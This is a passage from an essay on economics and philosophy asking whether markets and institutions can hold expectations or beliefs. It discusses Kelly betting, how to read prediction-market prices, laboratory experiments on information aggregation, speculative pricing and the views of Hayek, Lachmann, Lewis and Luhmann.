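The market's learning also depends on how its traders bet, so two markets with the same traders, beliefs and price can learn differently. Many gamblers stake only a fraction of what the Kelly rule recommends. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed that someone who does this bets exactly like a full Kelly trader whose belief lies between her own and the price. If A and B both halve their stakes, the price still starts at 0.6, but after the event occurs it rises only to 0.633. In a simulation in which 100 traders each bet a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price remained much more volatile and depended more on recent outcomes.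 An outcome from 17 rounds earlier counted for about half as much as a new one.

### What the price reveals about the traders

When traders don't follow the Kelly rule, the price may not equal their average belief. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, assumed that traders care only about their expected winnings, not risk. Each trader has a fixed budget, unrelated to his beliefs, and bets all of it on whichever side he thinks is underpriced. If the price is 60 cents, someone who thinks the chance is 61% bets as much as someone with the same budget who is certain.

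In such a market, the price equals the proportion of traders whose probability is above the price. If the 100 traders from the earlier example have €1 each, the sixty who think the chance of a rise is 70% bet €60 on it, and the forty who think it is 10% bet €40 against it, so the contract costs 60 cents. If the same people followed the Kelly rule, it would cost 46 cents. Their beliefs are the same in both markets, but only the first price suggests that a rise is more likely than not.

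Under Manski's assumptions, a price of 0.6 means that 60% of traders put the event's probability above 0.6. The average belief of all traders is lowest if those traders are only just above 0.6 and the others are at zero, which gives 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. It is highest if those traders are certain that the event will happen and the others are only just below 0.6, which gives 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84. In general, for a price *p*, the average lies between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*². This range is widest at a price of 0.5 and narrows towards 0 and 1. At a price of 0.98, for example, the average is between 0.96 and almost 1.

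Manski gives the example of a contract that would pay out if Saddam Hussein lost power in Iraq by June 2003. It traded at 75 cents in early October 2002, and economists had interpreted such prices as the probability of war. On Manski's assumptions, the traders' average probability that Hussein would go could have been anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The traders might all have held similar views, or some might have been nearly certain that he would stay and others that he would go.

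Learning from the price doesn't help if each trader moves only part of the way towards it, because each stays on the same side of the price as before and makes the same bets. And if traders' budgets are related to their beliefs, the price reflects opinions weighted by money rather than the opinions of the average trader.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) replied in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* with conditions under which the price equals the average belief. The two are equal under Kelly betting, for example, if traders' wealth is unrelated to their beliefs. Wolfers and Zitzewitz also found that the price is usually close to the average in a broad class of models, mainly because most people dislike risk and so bet more the more strongly they disagree with the price. Strong opinions therefore move the price further than weak ones, which doesn't happen with Manski's all-or-nothing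 bets. The gap between the price and the average belief grows as beliefs become more spread out, but in their models it remains small with ordinary levels of risk aversion.

This makes Manski's range look like a worst case rather than a typical error. But it doesn't restore the simple reading, because we can tell that the gap is small only if we know something about the traders' attitudes to risk and the spread of their beliefs. Manski suggested that anyone who wants to know what people expect should ask them, and pay them for accuracy if necessary.

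Marginal Revolution's blog post *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) replied differently, arguing that supporters of prediction markets claim that prices predict events well, not that they equal the average belief, and that Manski had offered no better way of combining people's information. This seems a fair defence of prediction markets. If events priced at 60 cents happen about 60% of the time, the price is a useful forecast whatever the traders think. But the defence gives up the claim that the forecast is the traders' belief, so it can't support a headline about what traders believe.

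### Paying for protection

A price can differ from the probability traders assign to an event, even when they all agree on it. Suppose a contract pays €1 if there is a recession, and everyone thinks the chance of one is 30%. People have less money in a recession, so they value an extra euro more, say 1.5 times as much as in good times. The recession contract is then worth 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45, and a contract that pays €1 if there is no recession is worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The two together must cost €1, because exactly one will pay out. The recession contract therefore costs 0.45/1.15, or about 39 cents.

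Someone who reads this price as a probability will conclude that the market expects a recession with 39% probability, although every trader puts it at 30%. The extra 9 cents is a risk premium, the amount that people pay for protection against a risk or demand for bearing it. The prices of interest-rate futures can include a risk premium too. A firm with large debts may buy protection against higher rates even if it thinks rates will probably stay the same, and such purchases can push the rate implied by the futures above what anyone expects.

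For this reason, central banks often compare market prices with other evidence. Exame's *Ata do Fed abre porta para alta acima de 0,25 ponto* (2026) reports that the Fed's October minutes discussed futures prices alongside a New York Fed survey of market participants. Futures prices implied a high probability of a quarter-point rise by the end of 2026 and two more by the middle of 2027. In the survey, the median respondent expected one rise in December, another in March 2027 and a cut in early 2028.

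A risk premium may account for part of the difference, but the survey and the futures also measure different things. A respondent who sees a three-in-four chance of two rises and a one-in-four chance of six may answer "two", the most likely number, although her average weighted by probability is three. The price of a futures contract depends on the unlikely outcomes too. The people who answer the survey may also differ from those whose trades set the price.

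A central bank may also think that the interest rate path implied by market prices is wrong. Hannon (2026), in *Bank of England hebt Zinsen erstmals seit Beginn des Iran-Kriegs an*, reported that before its November meeting the Bank of England had estimated that investors were assuming a rate of 5% by the end of 2027. The Bank raised its rate to 4% and signalled that it did not expect to go anywhere near 5%, which was partly a correction of investors' forecast of its own behaviour.

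Market prices influence central banks in turn. Exame reports that several Fed officials thought it less risky to leave interest rates unchanged in October because market prices already included later rises. Prices also affect borrowers directly. In Britain, mortgage rates had risen by a percentage point since the start of the Iran war, before the Bank of England acted, as government bond prices fell. So forward-looking prices can influence what happens next, as a person's expectations do. But they do so by guiding borrowers, lenders and officials, and an official can act on a price without thinking it is right.

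### A balance that nobody expects

Ludwig Lachmann, an economist of the Austrian school, would have rejected the idea that a market expects anything. In *From Mises to Shackle* (1976), he described forming an expectation as "an act of our mind" by which we try to glimpse an unknown future. Each person glimpses something different, so expectations diverge. A share's price moves until buyers and sellers are in balance, and it reflects "nothing but the daily balance of expectations".

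In the simplest case, nobody expects what the price seems to forecast. A buys at 0.6 because he thinks the event is more likely than that, and B sells because she thinks it is less likely. The price can stay at 0.6 because buying and selling balance. If both had thought the probability was 0.6, neither would have had a reason to trade.

Lachmann still thought that asset markets coordinate people. Trading can lead to a price at which optimists and pessimists are both content with what they hold, even though it can't make them agree. This differs from Hayek's compatibility of plans, in which everyone's expectations can come true. A and B have made compatible trades today, but they have staked money on opposite outcomes, so at least one of them will lose.

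Lachmann complained that Hayek was interested in expectations only insofar as they converge. Lachmann thought that markets spread knowledge because people can see which methods succeed and copy them. But markets can't spread better expectations this way, because by the time we know an expectation was right, it is too late to adopt it.

That is compatible with the guarantee for Kelly markets, which doesn't depend on knowing in advance which expectation will succeed. People whose earlier expectations did well automatically gain more weight in the market as they win money. This helps if those who were right before tend to be right again, as may be the case for weather or horse races, where similar events happen often and people's skill has time to show. It helps much less with a war or a new industry. Lachmann emphasised such unique events and approved of Mises's view that numerical probabilities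 don't apply to them.

The Kelly result also depends on bets paying out at some point. Lachmann drew a related distinction between cotton and shares. Expectations about the price of cotton next July tend to converge as July approaches, but a share is a claim to income with no final date. Someone who bets against a company may be right after ten years and still lose all her money in the third, when everyone else is optimistic. If so, the stock market doesn't reliably shift wealth to people with accurate beliefs about the companies.

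So Lachmann seems right that the price need not be anyone's expectation, and right to doubt that all markets learn as the Kelly market does. But he did not show that no market can have an expectation of its own. He concluded this by assuming that only a mind can expect something, which a defender of market expectations would dispute.

### A market built to have beliefs

*Logical Induction* (2016) describes a market designed so that its prices serve as one reasoner's beliefs. The design addresses a problem in probability theory. Ordinary probability theory requires a reasoner to be certain of every logical truth, but nobody has time to work out all the consequences of what they know. For example, someone who hasn't calculated the millionth digit of π may reasonably give a 10% probability to its being a 7, although the answer is already fixed. The paper is about what rules probabilities like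 this should follow.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, explain their proposed answer to that problem by analogy with a stock market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Prices change from day to day while a separate process keeps proving theorems. A price of 75 cents means the reasoner gives the sentence a 75% probability on that day.

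The traders are computer programs. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a limit but its possible gains grow without limit. The market is a "logical inductor" if no trader that runs reasonably fast can exploit it. We can build such a market by giving each possible trading program a budget and setting each day's prices so that the programs' combined trades can gain very little.

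The prices then have to be consistent with each other. If shares in a sentence and in its negation cost 40 and 50 cents, a trader could buy both for 90 cents and be sure of getting $1 in value. A logical inductor can't keep offering such bargains, so in the long run the two prices must add up to $1. Similarly, if a trader could spot a pattern in the digits of π with little computation, it would make money until the prices reflected the pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues report that logical inductors can therefore learn to predict theorems before the separate process has proved them.

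*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that if a share in a sentence paid out only when someone proved the sentence, its price would be the probability of a proof, not the probability that the sentence is true. If neither a sentence nor its negation has a proof, shares in both would be worth nothing. Logical induction avoids this by checking the traders' budgets against every "propositionally consistent world", meaning every way of calling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and fits the theorems proved so far. A sentence that no one can ever prove may therefore still have a sensible probability.

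This shows that a set of prices can do much of what a belief does, because the prices respond to evidence, are consistent with one another and apply to questions that nobody has yet answered. Lachmann's objection has little force here, because the traders are simple programs and nobody would look to them for the real expectations. But someone chose the rule that sets the prices, so in Hayek's terms the whole system is closer to an organisation than to a spontaneous order. On an ordinary exchange, by contrast, most questions have no price, and a trader who spots an inconsistency may not have enough money to remove it.

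### What it would mean to have no expectations

Someone who denies that markets or institutions have expectations might mean that they supply no forecast. The English language and money don't supply one, but a market in contracts on the next interest-rate decision does. A printed tide table does too, so supplying a forecast is a very weak requirement.

Or the denial might mean that nothing in the system could be surprised. If the tide comes in an hour late, the tide table doesn't change. In the Kelly market, an outcome changes the distribution of wealth, and a less expected outcome can change it more. When A and B set a price of 0.6, A gains a sixth of the total wealth if the event occurs, but B gains a quarter of it if the event doesn't. If A and B had both put the probability at 0.6, no money would have changed hands in either case. The market would have had the same forecast but no state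 that could be surprised, even if the outcome surprised both traders.

The denial might also mean that there is no subject to hold the expectation. A woman who expects a rate rise can fix her mortgage rate because of it, notice that it conflicts with something else she thinks, and later admit that she was wrong. We call the expectation hers largely because the same person can do all these things. In the market, A plans around a probability of 0.8 and B around 0.4. If the event doesn't occur, A was too confident and has lost money, but no one is accountable for the market's 0.6.

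For Lachmann, a subject has to be a mind. List and Pettit require less. Their robot has representations without being conscious, but it uses them to pursue its own goal of setting cylinders upright. If an engineer built a logical inductor into a machine that chose its actions by the prices, it would be natural to call those prices the machine's expectations. A bank, a house buyer and a central banker may also act on the price of a contract on the Fed's next decision, but each uses it for their own ends.

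## Can a market know or believe what none of its traders does?

People consult prices partly because they hope to learn something that no single trader could tell them. Suppose a parcel is in the shed, the garage or the hall. Ann has checked the shed and Bob has checked the hall, both without finding it. Neither knows where the parcel is, but together they know enough to work out that it is in the garage. Logicians say that a group has distributed knowledge of a fact when it follows from what the members know between them, whether or not any one of them knows it. Ann and Bob only have to talk, but traders often profit by keeping quiet, so it isn't obvious that a market could combine what they know. If it could, it might have a belief of its own, or it might only have helped the traders form theirs.

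### Two clues and a price

*Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets* (Plott and Sunder, 1983) reports on eleven markets that put student traders in much the same position as Ann and Bob. Each market had eight or twelve traders, who bought and sold certificates by calling out bids and offers. At the end of each period, a certificate paid a dividend that depended on which of three states, X, Y or Z, had come up. When the state was Z, half the traders had privately learned "not X" and the other half "not Y". Everyone knew the clues worked this way.

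In a laboratory market, a certificate is equally likely to be worth 50, 240 or 490 francs, the laboratory's currency. Each trader has a clue that rules out one value, and can estimate the certificate's worth by averaging the other two. If traders rely only on their own clues and have plenty of cash, the more optimistic half will bid the price up to their own estimate.

| True value | Clues | Traders' own estimates | Price from separate clues | Price from pooled clues |
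|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | "not 240", "not 490" | 270, 145 | 270 | 50 |
| 240 | "not 50", "not 490" | 365, 145 | 365 | 240 |
| 490 | "not 50", "not 240" | 365, 270 | 365 | 490 |

Corgnet, Deck and colleagues use this example in *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information* (2020) to show how traders could get from the first price to the second. Anyone with the clue "not 50" would pay up to 365. If nobody will pay more than 270, nobody has that clue, and the certificate must be worth 50.

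Plott and Sunder tried three forms of market. In the first, traders exchanged one kind of certificate, whose dividends differed from trader to trader. Prices didn't reflect the state, and in one of these markets they stayed about the same whatever the state was. On average, traders achieved 47% of the possible gains from trade. In the second form, dividends still differed, but each state had its own certificate, which paid only if that state occurred. Traders in these markets achieved around 90% of the possible gains. The third form again used one kind of certificate, but it paid every trader the same. In one of these markets, the certificate could be worth 50, 240 or 490, and these values were not equally likely. Over the last four periods, its true values were 240, 50, 490 and 490, and its average prices were 240, 50, 489 and 489.

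According to the 1988 version of the study, the theory of rational expectations, on which prices reflect everything the traders collectively know, predicted the same success in all three forms. Plott and Sunder suspected that success depended on whether traders could tell why others were bidding. In the first form, traders didn't know one another's dividends, so they couldn't tell whether a high bid came from someone with a good clue or someone with a high dividend. If all the dividends are the same, only the clue can explain the bid.

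Separate certificates also help traders infer each other's clues. A trader who knows that the state isn't Y can safely offer to sell Y certificates, which he knows are worthless. The first action was an offer of this kind in 12 of 18 periods, compared with about one in five expected by chance. Someone with the clue "not X" who sees Y certificates on offer can guess that the state is Z and start buying Z certificates.

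### When others repeated the experiment

The successes came from only five markets, two with separate certificates and three with equal dividends. Corgnet and colleagues repeated these five markets with four times as much data, using 144 undergraduates at Chapman University in California. Prices in the two types of market that had worked were no closer to the pooled value than to what traders would have paid based on their own clues alone. By one measure, the average distance between actual and predicted prices, the pooled value was the significantly worse predictor.

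Corgnet and colleagues also calculated how much the two studies should change someone's confidence that pooled clues predict prices better than separate ones. Someone who began 90% confident should have been 99.4% confident after the original study and only 1.8% confident after the repetition. The second figure looks too low, because the calculation is based on any real effect being as large as the original results implied. The repetition would almost certainly have found an effect that large, but it could have missed a smaller one.

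They then tried a combination the original study had left out, with separate certificates and the same dividends for everyone. In all eight sessions, prices were closer to the pooled value than to either rival prediction, but the average error ranged from less than a franc in one session to 108 francs in another. In one design, certificates worth 525 francs traded at an average of 510 in the twelfth period, but in the thirteenth, when the same kind of certificate was worthless, it still sold for 65.

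The traders seem to matter as well as the form of the market. Plott and Sunder had recruited students from Caltech, the University of Chicago's business school and the Indian Institute of Management in Ahmedabad, and Corgnet and colleagues thought this might explain part of the difference. In separate experiments, Corgnet, DeSantis and Porter (2020) found that prices combined information much better when all the traders had high scores for cognitive sophistication and knew that the others did too. The second condition makes sense, because inferring a clue from someone's bid is risky if he may have bid carelessly.

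Traders also need a reason to acquire information. Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2018), in *Information (non)aggregation in markets with costly signal acquisition*, made traders pay for their clues, and the markets then failed to combine the clues. Buying a clue improved a trader's results, but by less than it cost. This is a difficulty for the idea that a market knows everything its traders know, because the better a price reveals their information, the less anyone gains by paying for it.

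Economists still cite Plott and Sunder for the claim that prices can reveal a state that traders know only in part. Choo, Kaplan and Zhou (2025) do so, but add that prices sometimes fail to reveal it. The present evidence supports this qualified claim.

### Traders who know almost nothing

In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) tested how well a market does without sophisticated traders by replacing people with programs that bid at random. They measured how much of the possible gain from trade the market achieved, not whether its price reflected a hidden state.

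In one version, the programs could bid or ask anything within a wide range, so they could trade at a loss. They achieved about 78% of the possible gains on average over five markets, and less than half in the worst market. In the other version, buyers could not bid more than the goods were worth to them, and sellers could not ask less than their costs. The average rose to nearly 99%, slightly above the roughly 98% achieved by human traders, who were graduate business students.

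A small market shows how the limit helps. Two buyers value a sack of wheat at €10 and €6, and two sellers each have one sack, which cost them €4 and €8. The total gain is largest, at €6, when the first buyer gets the €4 sack and nobody else trades. If random traders ignore losses and trade until both sacks are sold, the total gain is €16 − €12 = €4, or 67% of the maximum, whoever buys from whom.

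With the limit, buyers and sellers meet in random pairs, each buyer bids anything up to his value, and each seller asks anything from her cost to €12. They trade if the bid is at least as high as the ask. The best pair has the widest range of prices to agree on, so it trades first about 71% of the time. Otherwise the total gain is again €4. The average total gain is about 90% of the maximum, although no trader is looking for the best trade.

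Gode and Sunder concluded that a market's efficiency comes largely from its structure and doesn't depend on the traders' motives or intelligence. They also claimed that the budget limit on traders brought prices close to the equilibrium. Gjerstad and Shachat rejected both conclusions in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*.

Gjerstad and Shachat's first objection was that the random traders' prices scatter much more widely than people's. In their simulations, the standard deviation of prices within a trading period was typically 8.53, against 1.70 for people in the same kind of market. The random traders' prices tend to narrow towards the equilibrium late in a period, as the traders with most to gain finish trading, but they swing widely again when the next period starts. When Gjerstad and Shachat ran a model in which traders used past bids and trades to estimate which offers others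 would accept, the standard deviation fell to 1.74.

Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that even the average price among random traders can be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are not symmetrical. Suppose ten sellers each have a sack that cost them €2, and only five buyers want one, at up to €10. Competition among the sellers should bring the price down to about €2. But if buyers and sellers are paired at random, name random prices up to €10 with no seller asking less than €2, and split the difference whenever they can trade, the average price is €6. Cliff and Bruten's own traders, which also bid partly at random but adjusted their prices through a simple form of learning, came significantly closer to human results.

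Gjerstad and Shachat's second objection matters more for agency. Gode and Sunder had called the limit a budget constraint and counted it among the rules of the market. But a buyer who values a sack of wheat at €10 may well have €50 in her pocket. To stop her from bidding €11, an exchange would have to know what the wheat is worth to her, and Hayek thought no authority could have that private knowledge. In a real market the limit would have to come from the buyer's own refusal to pay more than that.

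This restores part of Pettit's argument that a market's pattern is only as robust as the traders' wish for gain. That wish can be very weak and the pattern will still hold, since the programs don't look for the best price. But the market loses much of its efficiency when the programs can make trades at a loss.

### The Challenger accident

Outside the laboratory, the best-known case of a market that seemed to know something is the stock market's reaction to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after its launch on the morning of 28 January 1986. *The Complexity of Price Discovery in an Efficient Market* (Maloney and Mulherin, 2003) studied the shares of the shuttle's four main contractors, Lockheed, Martin Marietta, Morton Thiokol and Rockwell. All four had fallen by the end of the day, Morton Thiokol by nearly 12% and the others by about 3%. In June a presidential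 commission blamed the accident on a failed seal in one of the booster rockets, which Morton Thiokol had made.

Maloney and Mulherin found no sign that company insiders had sold that day, and could not say how the information reached the price. But engineers at Morton Thiokol had argued the night before against launching in the cold, because they feared the seals would fail. Other people could have watched the film and suspected the boosters. So the price may have fallen because trading combined many people's fragments of knowledge, or because a few traders made one good guess. We can't tell which from share prices alone, because they don't record what anyone believed.

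A larger percentage fall doesn't always mean that traders suspect a firm more, either. Suppose four firms each have a 25% chance of being blamed, and blame would cost the firm $400 million. Each firm's expected loss is $100 million, which is 10% of the value of a firm worth $1 billion but only 2% of one worth $5 billion. The smaller firm's shares fall by a larger percentage even though traders suspect both firms equally. To rule this out, one would have to compare the losses in dollars and know how much each firm stood to lose if blamed.

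It is also a single case, and people remember it because the market was right. With four candidates, the one at fault would fall most a quarter of the time by chance.

### A price above everyone's estimate

In all these cases, the price could at best reflect what the traders knew. Two theoretical results show how a price can differ from what the traders know even when every trader reasons well. The first is from Harrison and Kreps (1978), *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations*.

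Suppose a share pays €1 if this year's wheat harvest is large and nothing otherwise. Tomorrow's forecast will be for either a wet or a dry spring, and everyone thinks the two forecasts are equally likely. One group of traders believes that rain helps the harvest, and the other believes that rain harms it. Each group has many traders, who have plenty of cash and don't mind risk. Nobody can sell short, that is, sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less.

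| | First group's estimate | Second group's estimate | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| After a wet forecast | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| After a dry forecast | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Whatever the forecast, one of the groups will pay 80 cents tomorrow. Anyone who buys the share today can therefore count on selling it for 80 cents, so traders will pay up to 80 cents for it now. But a trader who had to keep it until the harvest would pay only 50. Harrison and Kreps call this behaviour speculative because the right to resell makes people pay more than they would if they had to hold the share for ever.

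A risk premium doesn't explain why this price differs from the average belief, since nobody here wants protection. In the Kelly market, the price always lies between the traders' lowest and highest probabilities, but this price of 0.8 can't be any average of 0.5 and 0.5.

If we treat this as a case of a market believing what no trader does, the market's beliefs are inconsistent. By the same reasoning, a second share that pays €1 if the harvest is not large also costs 80 cents. The two prices add up to €1.60, although exactly one of the shares will pay €1. If these prices are the market's beliefs, it gives an 80% chance to the harvest being large and an 80% chance to its not being large.

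Short sellers would push these prices down, because they could sell one of each share for a total of €1.60, pay out €1 after the harvest and keep 60 cents. So the example depends on the ban on short selling, or on something else that makes betting against a share difficult. It also needs traders who know that they read the same news in opposite ways and who aren't swayed by the other side's opinion. Neither condition seems especially strange in a stock market, though few real cases will be so extreme.

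### Guessing what others will guess

The second result holds even if traders agree on how to read the evidence. John Maynard Keynes had the basic idea in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), where he compared professional investment to a newspaper competition. Readers choose the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice. A reader who wants to win should pick the faces she thinks the others will pick, rather than those she likes best, and the others are trying to do the same.

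*Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets* (Allen, Morris and Shin, 2006) shows how this affects a price. One rational person's expectations obey the law of iterated expectations, under which her best estimate today of what she will estimate tomorrow is the same as her estimate today. If she expected to value a share at €70 tomorrow, she would have no reason to value it at €80 now. The average of many people's expectations doesn't obey this law.

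Suppose a share is really worth €100, but a public announcement, which turns out to be wrong, puts it at €60. Each of a large number of traders also has a private estimate. These estimates are as precise as the announcement, and their errors cancel out, so that they average €100. With nothing else to go on, each trader takes the midpoint between her private estimate *x* and the announcement *y*:

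her estimate of the value = *x*/2 + *y*/2

Averaged over all the traders this is €80, so the truth gets a weight of 1/2. Now ask each trader to guess that average. She knows that it lies halfway between the true value and the announcement, but she has to use her own estimate in place of the true value:

her guess at the average = (*x*/2 + *y*/2)/2 + *y*/2 = *x*/4 + 3*y*/4

These guesses average €70. The weight on the truth has halved, and it halves again each time the traders guess one another's guesses.

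| What the traders estimate | Weight on the truth | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| The value of the share | 1/2 | €80 |
| The average estimate of the value | 1/4 | €70 |
| The average guess at that average | 1/8 | €65 |
| One round further | 1/16 | €62.50 |

The announcement gains weight because everybody has seen it. A trader can learn something about the share from her private estimate, but less about what others think. She can be sure, however, that the announcement has affected them all. Precision is one divided by the variance of the errors. If private information has precision *b* and public information has precision *a*, the weight on the truth after *n* rounds is (*b*/(*a* + *b*))ⁿ.

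Traders have to guess in this way if they plan to sell before anyone learns what the share is worth. Those who will hold it to the end care about its value, so on average they will pay €80. If they will instead sell tomorrow, to others with the same announcement and equally good private estimates, they care about tomorrow's average and will pay only €70. This calculation leaves out what traders might learn from the price. Allen, Morris and Shin included that, along with random changes in the supply of shares that keep the price from revealing everything, and found that public information still had too much influence on the price.

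Here the traders have distributed knowledge of the right answer, because anyone who could average their private estimates would get €100. Yet each further round of trading before the value comes out moves the price away from €100.

### Whether the price is a belief

Whether the successful laboratory markets can be described as minds that put the clues together depends on how their prices reach the right answer. Suppose the states X, Y and Z are equally likely to begin with, and the true state is Z. Some traders know only that it isn't X, so they give Y and Z a probability of 1/2 each. The others know only that it isn't Y, so they give X and Z 1/2 each. A market that merely averaged the two groups' beliefs, as a Kelly market does, would give X and Y 1/4 each and Z 1/2, although the traders together have enough information to be certain of Z.

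In the session design where certificates worth 525 francs traded at 510, a buyer who used only his own clue would have valued them at 262.50, so people were paying almost twice that. Some may have simply followed a rising price, but the most natural explanation is that buyers had worked out the state from what others were doing. Once they had, the traders themselves knew it was Z, and we don't need to posit another knower. The price helped turn knowledge that was spread among the traders into knowledge that individual traders had. This fits the finding that clever traders who know that the others are clever are better at making such inferences.

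Gode and Sunder's programs also support Hayek's point about scattered knowledge. Each program's price limit is set by what the goods are worth to one trader, and the final allocation reflects nearly all of these values, though no program has access to any but its own. This doesn't support attributing a belief to the market, however, because the programs have no opinions and their prices fluctuate too much to serve as an estimate of the equilibrium.

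The distribution of wealth in the Kelly market is still the best candidate for a belief that belongs to the market, because the market's forecast improved while every trader's opinion stayed the same. That did not happen in the experiments with clues.

The results of Harrison and Kreps and of Allen, Morris and Shin don't prove that markets can't have beliefs, because people are inconsistent too. Someone can overestimate both the chance of rain and the chance of sunshine on the same afternoon, and we don't conclude that she has no beliefs. But when someone shows her that her two estimates add up to 160%, she has a reason to change at least one of them. The wheat traders could all agree that their two prices add up to €1.60 and still go on paying 80 cents for each share, because none of them has made a mistake to correct.

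## Do institutions have expectations, or only the people in them?

If an institution has expectations, events should be able to prove it wrong. One way to test for this is to check whether anything at the level of the institution registers an error, and whether the institution changes because of it. It isn't enough that some of the people involved notice the error and act differently.

### Which expectations judges protect

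A village grocer who has had the only shop for twenty years may confidently expect her customers to return next week. If a rival opens across the street with lower prices, half of them may leave. A court would act if the rival broke her window or stole her stock, but it won't give her back her customers, even though losing them costs her far more than a broken window would.

Hayek defended this difference in a chapter on judge-made law. He thought judges should protect only people's legitimate expectations about one another. These mainly concern who controls what. The grocer can rely on others not to use her shop or her money without her consent, but she can't rely on her neighbours to spend their own money there. The law lets someone open a business even if he expects it to ruin another.

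Hayek's reason was that many expectations come true only because other people are free to change their plans. Suppose a mill burns down and the bakery it supplied turns to a second mill. The second mill then has less flour for a biscuit maker, who had expected to go on buying there but had no contract. He is disappointed, but 500 households get the bread they expected. If a court made the second mill keep supplying him, the bakery would close, the café that buys its bread would let down its own customers, and so on. Hayek thought that if everybody had to go on doing what others expected of them, the whole order would soon break down.

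He therefore wanted the law to protect whichever expectations would allow the most expectations to come true overall. But he didn't explain how to count them. It seems odd to give the grocer's hope of keeping her livelihood the same weight as a shopper's hope of saving 5p on a tin of beans. The rules also affect what people expect, as Hayek recognised. Grocers who know their customers may leave will rely on them less, and so be disappointed less often. His argument shows that the law can't protect every expectation, but it doesn't settle which ones to protect.

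All these expectations belong to people, but the law itself might still register errors. Hayek described cases in which two people rely in good faith on two accepted rules that turn out to conflict in unforeseen circumstances. The judge, whom Hayek called an "organ" of the order he serves, then has to change one of the rules. A person notices the conflict, but the ruling can bind later judges who have never thought about the problem, long after that person has died.

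This works better for some errors than for others. Hayek wrote that case law is in some respects a "one-way street", because a judge who overturns a settled rule disappoints everyone who relied on it. He also thought that the law on masters and servants had favoured the masters, whose class supplied almost all the judges. Such unfair rules can be consistent with one another, so no conflict between them reveals the unfairness. Hayek concluded that legislation sometimes has to correct judge-made law.

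The law might also improve without any judge noticing an error. In separate 1977 articles, the economist Paul Rubin and the legal scholar George Priest argued that people go to court more often over wasteful rules because they have more to gain from changing them. For example, suppose people challenge a bad rule ten times a century and a good one twice, and the judge always tosses a coin to choose between them. The bad rule is then replaced at a rate of five times a century and the good one at a rate of once, so in the long run the good rule is in force five sixths of the time.

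In this example, the law's errors show up in the number of lawsuits, much as the Kelly market's errors showed up in the distribution of money. But a rule's costs show up only if somebody has a reason to sue over them. A rule that costs each of ten thousand tenants £5 may never reach a court. And nothing in the process represents how things were supposed to turn out, so it seems closer to natural selection than to an expectation.

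### Institutions made of expectations

Many institutions have no judges. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis gave an example from Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both people rang back, each found the line engaged, and if both waited, the call did not resume. Residents came to follow a convention that the original caller would ring back.

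Roughly, on Lewis's definition, a regularity in how people behave in a recurring situation is a convention if everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform as long as the others do. There must also be another regularity that would have served instead, such as having the other person ring back. All of this must be common knowledge, which means everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.

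A newcomer used to the opposite convention will hear the engaged tone and learn from it. If newcomers keep arriving and don't learn, the old residents will do better to switch once more than half the people they talk to follow the other convention. The convention in Oberlin will then have changed because individual residents, and nothing else, noticed their errors and adjusted.

The same is true of a footpath. Butler (2026), in *Hayek's Law, Legislation and Liberty*, uses this example from Hayek to explain how customs grow. Each person who crosses a field flattens the grass a little and makes that route easier for the next, so a path forms that nobody intended. If the route floods, people walk round it and the grass grows back. The path helps walkers predict which route will be easy, but only the walkers can be surprised when it floods.

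Conventions like Oberlin's are easy to keep because everyone wants to coordinate. But people also follow rules they would rather break, and in *The Grammar of Society* (2006) the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri explained why, using two kinds of expectation. A person has an empirical expectation if she believes that enough other people follow the rule, and a normative expectation if she believes that enough other people think she ought to follow it and may punish her if she doesn't. According to Bicchieri, a social norm exists when enough people know the rule and prefer to follow it provided they have both expectations.

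A norm can persist even when these expectations are wrong. Ten grocers may all close on Sundays because each thinks the others would disapprove of opening, even if nine of them would like to open. *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), by Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott, describes a real case in Saudi Arabia. Their survey found that most of the young married men they studied privately supported women working outside the home but substantially underestimated how many other men did too. The norm had depended on this widespread mistake, and when the researchers told some of the men the true figure, those men became more willing to help their wives look for work.

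On this analysis, an institution such as a convention or a norm consists of expectations but has none of its own.

### Luhmann's two kinds of expectation

Before the Battle of Trafalgar in 1805, Admiral Nelson signalled to his fleet that "England expects that every man will do his duty". Here "expects" expressed a demand, not a forecast. If a sailor had hidden below deck, nobody would have concluded that England had been wrong about him and should expect less.

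The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann (1985), in *A Sociological Theory of Law*, made this difference central to his account of law. People revise a cognitive expectation when it is disappointed, but they keep a normative one. (Bicchieri uses "normative expectation" differently, for a belief about what others think one ought to do.) The same event can disappoint both kinds. After a theft, the grocer stops predicting that her stock is safe and buys a camera, but she still thinks the thief had no right to take it. Luhmann thought science specialises in cognitive expectations and law in normative ones. A failed prediction gives scientists a reason to change their theory, but a theft gives a court no reason to make theft legal.

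Luhmann agreed with Lewis that people have to form expectations about one another's expectations. But he thought these expectations are structures of a social system, which consists of communications, not of people or their thoughts. If a stranger asks the time, "it's raining" doesn't fit as a reply, whatever either person is thinking. Similarly, a shopper who hands over €3 for a loaf has paid for it even if she was thinking about something else.

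This account explains better than one that starts with individuals how an expectation can outlast everyone who once held it, and why people can break a rule every day without refuting it. It also affects how we should apply the test. The law doesn't fail by staying the same after a theft, because a theft doesn't show that the law was mistaken. We should ask whether the law can find out that one of its own rules is bad.

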